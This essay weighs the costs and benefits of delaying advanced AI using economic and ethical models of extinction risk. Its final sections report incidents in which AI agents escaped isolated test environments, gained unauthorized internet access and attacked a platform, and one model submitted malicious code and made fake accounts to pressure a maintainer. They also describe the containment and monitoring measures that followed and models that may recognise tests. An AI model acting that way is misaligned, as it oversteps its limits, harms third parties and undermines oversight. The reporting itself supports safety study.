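A 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which one of Habryka's opponents cited, is more helpful. The researchers asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of one British sample thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller catastrophe. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when the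 researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have had an extremely good future.

People seem to care about later generations, but this concern is harder to notice when they are thinking about billions of violent deaths. That supports Habryka's guess about infertility. It doesn't show how many years of their own lives people would give up, because survey respondents don't actually have to give up any.

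### Killing 97 percent of people so that 3 percent can live longer

Bostrom adds in footnote 21 that the extinction risk in his models, including the 97 percent threshold for launching now rather than never, could also represent the fraction of humanity expected to die. One reader thought the footnote undermined much of the paper.

The reader imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. About 250 million people would survive, and the average person would get 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. The deal therefore gets the same score in the model as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If a lottery chose the survivors, each person would have a 3 percent chance of surviving in either case, so adding risk aversion to the model wouldn't make the scores differ.

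Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. The reader argued that anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should think the gamble is worse, because 250 million survivors could rebuild civilization, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. If both judgments are right, the gamble must be monstrous too.

The same problem arises with less extreme numbers. In both examples in the table above, the launch that is best for living people carries a risk of about 19 percent. The equivalent deal would kill about 1.5 billion people so that everyone else could live for 1,400 years, and hardly anybody would accept that either.

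Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. The deal would also produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived for centuries, whereas the gamble gives everyone the same fate.

These replies weaken the reader's argument. If the deal is monstrous mainly because it involves deliberate killing, the gamble might not involve that and so might be less wrong, even though its expected outcome is worse. But the first reply is only partly convincing, because launching a system with a known 19 percent chance of killing everyone is much closer to killing than ordinary technological progress is. Both replies also rely on considerations outside the model. Footnote 21 therefore shows that an increase in average life expectancy is not enough to make a risky launch right, though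 it doesn't prove that such a launch is wrong.

The economist Charles Jones explicitly makes the same simplification in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His models treat the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because either way each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. He notes that many people feel the two risks aren't symmetric, which could mean accepting less risk from AI. That follows if extinction is worse, as it is for anyone who gives future lives some weight. Someone who cares only about equality among the living might consider the death of 10 percent worse.

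### Whether AI could carry on in humanity's place

Barnett argues that the astronomical case for delay fails even if future lives count, because it was designed for disasters such as an asteroid impact, which could leave the Earth with no intelligent life. An AI that destroyed humanity would itself survive, so he calls this a "catastrophe of replacement," which wouldn't forfeit the 10^23 future lives. We would then have to weigh the danger to living people against the benefits to them, as we do on a person-affecting view.

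Barnett has also compared replacement by AI to the succession of generations, since everyone alive today will die and leave the world to others anyway. If those others have rich lives, he sees no impartial reason why they must be human. He suspects that many arguments for delay rest on an unstated preference for the human species.

The argument works only if the AI can survive without people. Toby Tremlett pointed out that if a biological weapon made with AI wiped out humanity, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. The future would then be lost just as it would be after an asteroid impact.

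The argument also depends on the successors having experiences. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an advanced society that builds marvelous things but contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. *Unpicking Extinction* observes that he doesn't seem to explain what would be bad about this, or for whom. On the impersonal view, the problem is that such a world would contain no good lives.

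Barnett considers this worry confused, because he sees no reason why brains should produce moral value but equally sophisticated computers should not. But AI successors could be conscious and still have lives very unlike ours. Dylan Richardson replied that AI minds might exist only in brief episodes, or feel mostly pain, and that Barnett was far too confident that they would resemble human minds. Nobody knows how to test such systems for consciousness, so nobody can rule out a future in which they feel nothing or one in which they are miserable.

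Critics also doubted that AI would value what people value. Human generations share genes and a culture, so parents can expect their descendants to share many of their values. Barnett answered that developers train AI on human writing, which connects it to human culture too, and that an AI civilization could turn out better than ours as easily as worse. His answer is reasonable for AI that people have trained successfully, but less reassuring for AI that has killed everyone, since that AI would not share one of humanity's most important values.

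A commenter called Denkenberger made a different objection, that replacement would be a merely local disaster only if the AI future were worth almost exactly as much as the human one. With so many lives at stake, Denkenberger argued, even a tiny difference in value would outweigh everything that happens to people alive today. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone the loss of human control by a period that is short in astronomical terms. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but said Barnett's reply requires certainty.

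Denkenberger's argument is stronger if one accepts the impersonal view. If an AI civilization would be worth 1 percent less than a human one with 10^23 lives, and preventing a takeover has only a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping humans in control for good, the expected gain is still 10^12 lives, over 100 times the number of people alive. But if the AI civilization would be worth 1 percent more, the same calculation favors letting AI take over. Vasco Grilo added that dinosaurs would presumably have objected to the rise of mammals, and that any difference in value might fade with time.

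The stakes therefore remain astronomical under Barnett's argument, but whether they favor delay depends on what AI minds would be like. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports delay purely to increase the total value of the future. Many supporters, however, simply want humanity to continue. People don't usually need an impartial justification for wanting their own descendants to survive, though Barnett may call that a bias toward one species.

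### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone who is unsure which view is right can multiply the value each view gives an outcome by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results. If both views value a present life equally, a one-in-a-thousand chance that future lives count fully has the same effect as giving each of them a thousandth of the weight of a present life. The table shows how much a one-year delay must then lower extinction risk to break even, assuming that AI would prevent every death and using Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^16 future people on Earth.

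| Probability that future lives count fully | Loss from extinction, in present lives | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| One in a million | 18 billion | 0.34 points |
| One in a thousand | 10 trillion | 0.0006 points |
| One in two | 5 quadrillion | 0.000001 points |

On this approach, somebody who is 99.9 percent sure that future people don't count should act almost as if they do. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found in 2017 that when populations are large enough, views that add up the value of all lives dominate the calculation even if they are very unlikely to be right. Some people accept this result, while others see it as a reason to reject the method, because it gives the most influence to whichever view involves the largest numbers. The method also assumes that one can compare the importance of a death on one view with its importance on another,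 and there is no agreed way to do that.

Bostrom prefers a moral parliament, which he proposed with Ord in 2009. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability of being right, and the delegates bargain before they vote. A single delegate out of a thousand can't dictate the outcome, however high the stakes are according to the view they represent.

Bargaining could work well here because the two sides want different things. Delegates for future generations care a great deal about the risk at launch and hardly at all about the date. Delegates for the living care about both, but as the earlier examples showed, waiting ten more years may reduce their life expectancy by only a tenth. In return for waiting, they could ask for faster drug trials and much more research on aging, which would take little away from future generations. If that research succeeded, fewer people would die during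 the wait.

Both sides could also support more spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even giving no weight to future generations. The essay *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* argues that making AI safety a very high priority probably requires some concern for future people. The two claims are compatible, since someone who cares only about the living could support a large safety budget but oppose a fifty-year ban.

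A parliament with substantial delegations on both sides would probably reject both a launch at a 19 percent risk and a wait of a million years. Between those extremes, the result depends on how many seats each view gets, and Bostrom doesn't say how he would divide them.

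## How much extinction risk economic models would accept

Economists usually imagine a single planner who adds up everyone's well-being and chooses the option with the largest expected total. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses this method to calculate how much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI's potential benefits. His answers range from almost none to over 90 percent, depending mostly on how much extra wealth improves people's lives and whether AI would also lengthen them.

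### What extra wealth is worth

Economists describe well-being with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's yearly consumption (what they spend on goods and services) into a number. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or u(c) = ū + ln c if γ is 1, which is called log utility. Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, another dollar adds half as much to their well-being as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

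Jones chooses ū to match the value that Americans place on a year of life. US agencies count the prevention of one death as worth about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. In the model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

where u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit of consumption adds. Setting v to 6 for the average American makes ū equal to 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3.

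In all three cases, the average American's utility today is 6. If γ is 2, utility can never rise above 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the largest possible gain is a twelfth. Log utility has no ceiling, because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

(Bostrom's model also contains a γ, but his measures how quickly extra years of life lose their value. Jones assumes that, apart from discounting, they don't lose any.)

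### When to switch AI off

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by g a year while it runs, but each year also brings an extinction risk of δ. The planner decides in advance to run AI for T years. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume e^(gT) times as much as people do today, so the planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

Running AI a little longer adds well-being at the rate g × c × u′(c), through higher consumption, and loses it at the rate δ × u(c), through the risk of extinction. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

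δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or v(c) = g/δ.

The planner should therefore run AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so the risk eventually outweighs the benefit of more growth.

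| Curvature | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches AI on, whatever the curvature, because growth divided by risk is only 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. With 10 percent growth, the limit is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below the limit.

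Under log utility, making AI safer would also make extinction more likely, because the planner would run it for longer. If the yearly risk were only 0.5 percent, the planner would run AI for 140 years, until consumption was more than a million times today's, and accept a total risk of 50 percent. This strange result is a good reason to distrust log utility when the changes in wealth are enormous.

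Under the rule, the acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. If γ is 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would run AI for a while even at a 2 percent yearly risk. With twice the average consumption, the value rises to 13 years, and the person would refuse even at 1 percent. Jones concludes that people in poor countries would be more willing to take the risk, which resembles Bostrom's argument about the worse off. But the formula gives implausible results for the very poor. With γ at 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that a person living on $3.00 a day would be better off dead.

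### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Jones's second model is closer to the dispute over delay because it lets AI save lives as well. The planner either launches AI now, with a one-time risk of killing everyone, or never launches it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or, in what Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite at once. The death rate either stays at 1 percent or falls by half, and in the second case life expectancy rises to 200 years.

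The table shows the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

| Curvature | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

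When γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies little risk. With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if incomes otherwise stayed the same. But ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is about one in fourteen.

Halving the death rate raises the extinction risk the model would accept by much more than extra consumption does. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units." A second car adds less to well-being than the first, but in this model a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from discounting.

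A short calculation shows where most of the 29 percent comes from. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and 1 percent of people die each year. Together these reduce the weight of each future year by 2 percent, so the whole future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life today. With half the death rate, the reduction is 1.5 percent a year and the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Launching is better if

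(1 − δ) × 67 > 50, or δ < 25%.

Faster growth raises this limit to 29 percent if γ is 2, and to 26.5 percent if γ is 3. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not healthier should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure diseases.

The limit depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, it is about 19 percent if AI cuts the death rate by 30 percent, and about 10 percent if AI cuts it by a tenth. When the cures arrive matters less. If the death rate halved ten years after the launch instead of immediately, the limit would fall from 29 to 26 percent.

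Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect AI to make the economy grow at up to 20 or 30 percent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. Even so, their planner may prefer not to build such AI if nobody can remove the extinction risk entirely. They find that only an unbounded utility function can overturn this result. Faster growth also has a small effect in Jones's model, where raising the growth rate under AI from 10 to 30 percent increases the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 percent to about 6 percent when γ is 2.

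Measuring individual deaths and extinction in the same units is also questionable. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who aren't purely selfish can have children so that part of what they care about survives their own deaths, but extinction would kill the children too. Anyone who cares about what survives them should accept less extinction risk than Jones's planner does.

### How concern for the future can justify a 90 percent risk

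In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a singularity falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if γ is 2, and from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent if γ is 3. This limit approaches zero as the weight on the future grows, because extinction would destroy an almost unlimited number of good years, while wealth would improve each year by only a limited amount.

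If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90 percent. In this version, the discount rate after allowing for births is −0.45 percent, because births add people to the future faster than impatience reduces its weight. Adding a 1 percent death rate gives 0.55 percent, which makes the future worth 1/0.0055, or about 180 years. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent gives 0.05 percent, which makes the future worth 2,000 years. A successful launch would therefore make the future 11 times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of success would be enough.

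Most of those extra years belong to people who don't exist yet. Jones keeps the birth rate the same when the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever. He thinks this assumption isn't important, and gives another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population then doubles once and stops growing. The planner would still accept a large risk, but at most 50 percent instead of 91.

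This planner counts future people, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. This is because Jones offers only two choices, launching now or never. Never launching means nobody's life expectancy ever rises above 100, which is a permanent loss rather than a delay.

One can add a third choice, waiting a year. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth from AI and a one-time risk of 2 percent, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.16 percentage points, assuming AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay must lower the risk by 0.62 points, roughly four times as much. At a 20 percent risk, which is still below the 29 percent limit, a reduction of 0.26 points would be enough. Jones's limits, like Bostrom's 97 percent threshold, compare launching with never launching, so a launch that passes this test may still be worth postponing.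 Jones agrees that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk any further.

### Houlden's model of a pause

Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), named after Jones's paper, modifies the first model. In his version, the economy grows by 2 percent a year whenever AI is switched off, and a pause can make AI safer. He also spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs, instead of imposing it all at once.

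The planner is more cautious if the economy also grows without AI. With nearly log utility, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37. If γ is 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs it at all. Jones's original model overstates the case for AI because, without AI, its economy never grows again. If AI brings 30 percent growth, adding 2 percent growth without AI makes little difference.

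Houlden then considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth. Depending on the assumptions, the pause's effect on the expected value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent. The gain was largest when utility was nearly logarithmic and the planner discounted the future very little.

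Finally, he let the planner choose how long to pause, with longer pauses lowering the yearly risk further. In one case a five-year pause lowered it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and in another a 13-year pause lowered it to 0.27 percent. His first results suggested that any pause was a mistake if γ was high, even at a very low discount rate. In August 2025 he announced an error in his code, which had selected choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

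For example, suppose that γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent, AI brings 30 percent growth, and each year of pause lowers the yearly risk by about 10 percent. In a model with Houlden's assumptions, the best pause lasts about 14 years. It lowers the total extinction risk from 2.4 to 1.5 percent, even though the planner afterward runs AI for six years instead of two and a half. But skipping the pause would lower the expected value of the future by only about 1 percent.

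In Houlden's model, AI brings only economic growth, so a pause leaves people poorer than they could have been but doesn't shorten their lives. His results therefore cover only the economic loss from delay, and the best pause would be shorter if AI also cured diseases.

### Pausing science

Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would be better off if all scientific research stopped for a year. He considers the danger that advances in biology will let small groups design deadly viruses. He deliberately leaves out the risk of AI acting against human interests, but his question involves the same tradeoff as delaying AI, since faster science brings both cures and dangers sooner.

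He begins with a parent who could delay the dangerous period by a year. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of that period. Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. The expected loss is therefore 2d lifetimes. But a year of science also improves the grandchild's life, by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. Science and the pause are equally good if

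2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, or d ≈ 0.2%.

Clancy's full models give a slightly lower break-even point, between about 0.12 and 0.15 percent a year. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which biosecurity experts debated with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The experts' forecasts imply an extra risk of about 0.04 percent a year, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply 0.002 percent. Even the experts' figure, which is comparable to a year of COVID-19 deaths every two and a half years, is well below the level at which a pause would help.

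Clancy uses log utility and values a year of life at two years of consumption, while Jones values it at six. With Jones's value, the income gain would be worth a third as much, but the parent's break-even point would fall only from about 0.2 percent to 0.15 percent, because two-thirds of the benefit of science comes from longer lives. As in Jones's second model, these health gains are measured in the same units as the danger.

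The answer is much less clear once Clancy includes extinction. The tournament answers imply a yearly extinction risk from engineered viruses of about 1 in 4,400 according to the experts and 1 in 625,000 according to the superforecasters. Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on the value of the long-run future, which Clancy measures in years of the present world population's well-being. He would favor a pause if that future is worth more than 95 to 470 such years on the experts' estimate, depending on how he models health, or at least 19,000 on the superforecasters'. Many people who expect humanity to last for centuries would therefore choose a pause if they trusted the experts' figures but not if they trusted the superforecasters'.

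Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The forecasters who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, which suggests to him that some of them were generally pessimistic. He estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. That seems rather confident, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

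His result doesn't apply directly to AI. He assumes that research takes 74 years to improve the average person's life, partly because technology spreads slowly to poor countries, but accelerationists expect AI to help much sooner. In his model, a pause also only postpones the dangerous period by a year, whereas in Bostrom's and Houlden's models it makes that period safer.

### How much to spend on safety

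Like delay, spending on safety can lower the risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculates how much to spend this way. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP to limit COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it infected.

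In Jones's main example, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied from zero to 2 percent and spending to reduce it ranged from useless to very effective. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. Gilson (2026) reports that 1 percent of GDP in the United States is more than $310 billion a year, and that Jones told him the right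 amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

These recommendations look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main example, each American would pay about $13,000 a year, or $134,000 over ten years, to lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The model appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost.

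With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero, and spending 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.6 percent. Jones's broader conclusion still holds for people who think the risk is higher than that. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

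A little concern for future people would also justify a large safety budget. In another version, Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population and assumes each member has twice as much life ahead as the average person now. Optimal spending in the corrected model is then about 2.7 percent of GDP, even if the risk is only 1 percent. The claim that large safety budgets make sense without any concern for future generations therefore depends on a higher risk than Jones assumed.

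### What competing companies would accept

A company with rivals has different incentives from a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one does what seems best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company can't stop the others by slowing down alone, and it may believe it is more careful than they are, so it keeps racing.

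According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman used a model to show that society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and fall partly on people who didn't cause them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modeled competition between companies and found that, in a large enough market, they race to build AGI even when they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Companies may therefore take a risk that Jones's planner would reject.

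## How much safety a year of delay would buy

For people alive today, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than the break-even amount. That amount is fairly easy to calculate, but how much a year would lower the risk is much harder to estimate, and no study has measured it.

### The break-even risk reduction

In the simplest earlier formula, a one-year delay leads to F × D deaths, where D is the 62 million people who die in a year and F is the preventable share. With N people alive (8.2 billion), lowering extinction risk by Δ saves Δ × N lives in expectation, so the two are equal when

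Δ = F × D/N.

This gives the familiar 0.75 percentage points if AI would prevent every death, and 0.075 points if it would prevent a tenth of them.

This slightly overstates what a delay must achieve, because people who die while waiting miss the benefits of AI only if its launch would have succeeded. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, the figure becomes

Δ = (1 − p) × F × D/N.

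The higher the risk from AI, the less a year of delay has to reduce it to be worthwhile. With F at 1, the required reduction is 0.6 percentage points when the risk is 20 percent, 0.38 points when it is 50 percent, and less than 0.08 points when it is 90 percent.

Counting life-years usually lowers the figure too, because most people who die are old. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, plus any years that AI would have added. The table uses the three kinds of medical progress from the earlier comparison of life-years lost and leaves out the correction for p.

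| What comes a year late | Break-even, counting deaths | Break-even, counting life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for diseases that cause 30% of deaths | 0.23 points | 0.07 points |
| A treatment that postpones aging by 20 years | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for everyone | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

The choice of measure makes no difference in the last row, because an 85-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years of life as a child would.

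The reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay for a given person also depends on age. About 4.3 percent of American men aged 25 die before they turn 45, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. A young man who cared only about himself should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while a 70-year-old in a rich country should want a reduction of about 2 points.

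Counting future people lowers the figure for everyone. Adding one later generation as large as today's population halves it, and counting the 10^16 future people considered earlier reduces it to almost zero.

### The argument over one point a year

In online debates about pausing AI, people often round the highest figure up to one percentage point and conclude that AI should be slowed only if each year of delay lowers extinction risk by more than that. One participant considered a ten-year pause that halves a 2 percent risk. It would remove one point of risk, but about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of humanity, would die in the meantime. Even a two-year pause with the same effect would fail the test. Another participant accepted the arithmetic for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected each year of a pause to lower the risk by notably more than one point.

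A critic of the rule objected that a society that consistently followed it would probably die out within a century, because it would accept up to a 1 percent chance of extinction every year in return for faster AI. The arithmetic is right, since a society that ran a 1 percent risk every year would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 years.

But the rule limits how much risk reduction a society gives up, not how much risk it runs each year. Suppose that launching superintelligence is a single event with a 10 percent risk, and that a year's delay would lower the risk by half a percentage point. A society following the rule launches immediately and runs the 10 percent risk only once. Someone in the debate replied similarly that humanity will probably face few other choices between its control of the future and much longer lives.

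The objection is stronger if each new system carries a fresh risk, as Häggström warned. Accepting a 1 percent risk every year would then lead to the outcome the critic fears. However, the one-point figure comes from today's death rate. If AI brought that rate down to the 0.07 percent a year that Bostrom assumes, another year of delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.07 points to be worthwhile. A society that updated its threshold would face about a 7 percent risk of extinction over the following century, compared with 63 percent if it kept the 1 percent threshold. The objection therefore applies to people who keep the old threshold after most deaths have stopped, or who keep taking risks for cures that never come.

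The rule also allows a society to lower the risk without delaying AI, for instance by spending more on alignment research or supervising its AI systems more closely. If these measures work, the society won't run a 1 percent risk every year, but a delay will also remove less risk.

Deciding each year whether to continue a pause could also lead people to cancel one that is worthwhile as a whole. One participant guessed that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent, such a pause would lower it by ten percentage points, when a reduction of only about three is enough to break even. But if researchers spend the first year building tests, they might lower the risk by just 0.3 points that year. Anyone who judged that year by itself would cancel the pause.

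A fixed threshold of one percentage point is also too strict when the risk is high. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 0.9 points a year, the rule implies that society should launch now. But with the rising death rate used earlier and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, people alive today would do best to wait about 18 years, until the risk was about one in three. This is a better reason to reject the rule than the claim that it leads to extinction within a century.

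Some participants proposed much lower thresholds because they also care about the future. One would accept a year of delay for a 0.1-point reduction in risk, or only 0.002 points if delay didn't also leave time for a war or pandemic to disrupt careful development. Their opponent thought ordinary morality implied a threshold closer to one point, since people spend far more on health care than on preventing human extinction. These thresholds are personal judgments that differ by up to a factor of 500, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about a pause.

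### How large the risk is, and how fast it might fall

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) collects several older estimates of the danger from AI. Experts in a 2014 survey gave an average probability of 18 percent that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe. In a later survey, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI this century at about 10 percent. These estimates cover different outcomes, some of which people would survive.

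More recent estimates are in the same range. The survey Jones cites gave medians of 5 and 10 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considers current models low-risk.

A delay can't remove more risk than exists, so these estimates limit how long a delay could be worthwhile for people alive today. If AI would prevent every death, eliminating a 5 percent risk would justify a delay of at most about seven years, and eliminating a 10 percent risk would justify at most about 13. The limits would be much longer if AI would prevent only a small share of deaths.

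McAleese also made one of the few explicit guesses about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. He put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 percent, and guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point, so that solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expected fairly steady progress because, although researchers would solve the easiest problems first, more people would join them and their experiments would become more relevant as AI came closer to superintelligence.

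At a 50 percent risk, one point a year is well above the break-even figure of 0.38, even if AI would prevent every death. But McAleese was comparing AI with other existential risks, such as asteroids, and considered an error of a factor of ten acceptable for that purpose. That error is too large here, because a year's delay would be well below break-even if the true figure were a tenth of a point and far above it if the figure were ten points.

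The rates of safety progress in Bostrom's models are also assumptions. Barnett thinks delay would barely lower the risk, while others expect a few years to halve it, and neither side has a measurement to support its view. Researchers can measure how often AI systems misbehave in tests or how quickly developers stop them, but nobody knows how to convert such results into a probability of extinction. Because people can end a pause that achieves too little but can't reverse extinction, this uncertainty is a reason to try a short pause and see what it achieves.

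### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the time. Engineers isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and extended automatic monitoring to many more training runs and tests. This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

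The improvements didn't prevent another agent from gaining unauthorized internet access about a month after OpenAI announced them (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

Monitors had noticed the problem within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI added two independent layers of barriers. It now trains frontier models without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. An order to stop research work halts the models' output within 35 seconds. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research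 said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed all of AI's benefits by that long, and AI would prevent every death, lowering extinction risk by just 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, would have justified them. The true delay was surely much shorter, because only one company stopped, and only part of its work. It seems plausible that the pauses were worthwhile, but most of the known gains were in containing AI systems rather than aligning them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI itself says alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. Better containment may also do little against a superintelligence.

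OpenAI also raised its standard of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes that developers document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but the company calls that goal "aspirational."

### Whether wide use has shown AI to be safe

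The July attack weakens Barnett's argument that current models' good behavior is a reason for confidence. The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so the public could not have learned how it would behave from using ChatGPT. In August, Altman said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

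Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute. With internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but described it as a test more often, so they may be safer or just better at recognizing tests.

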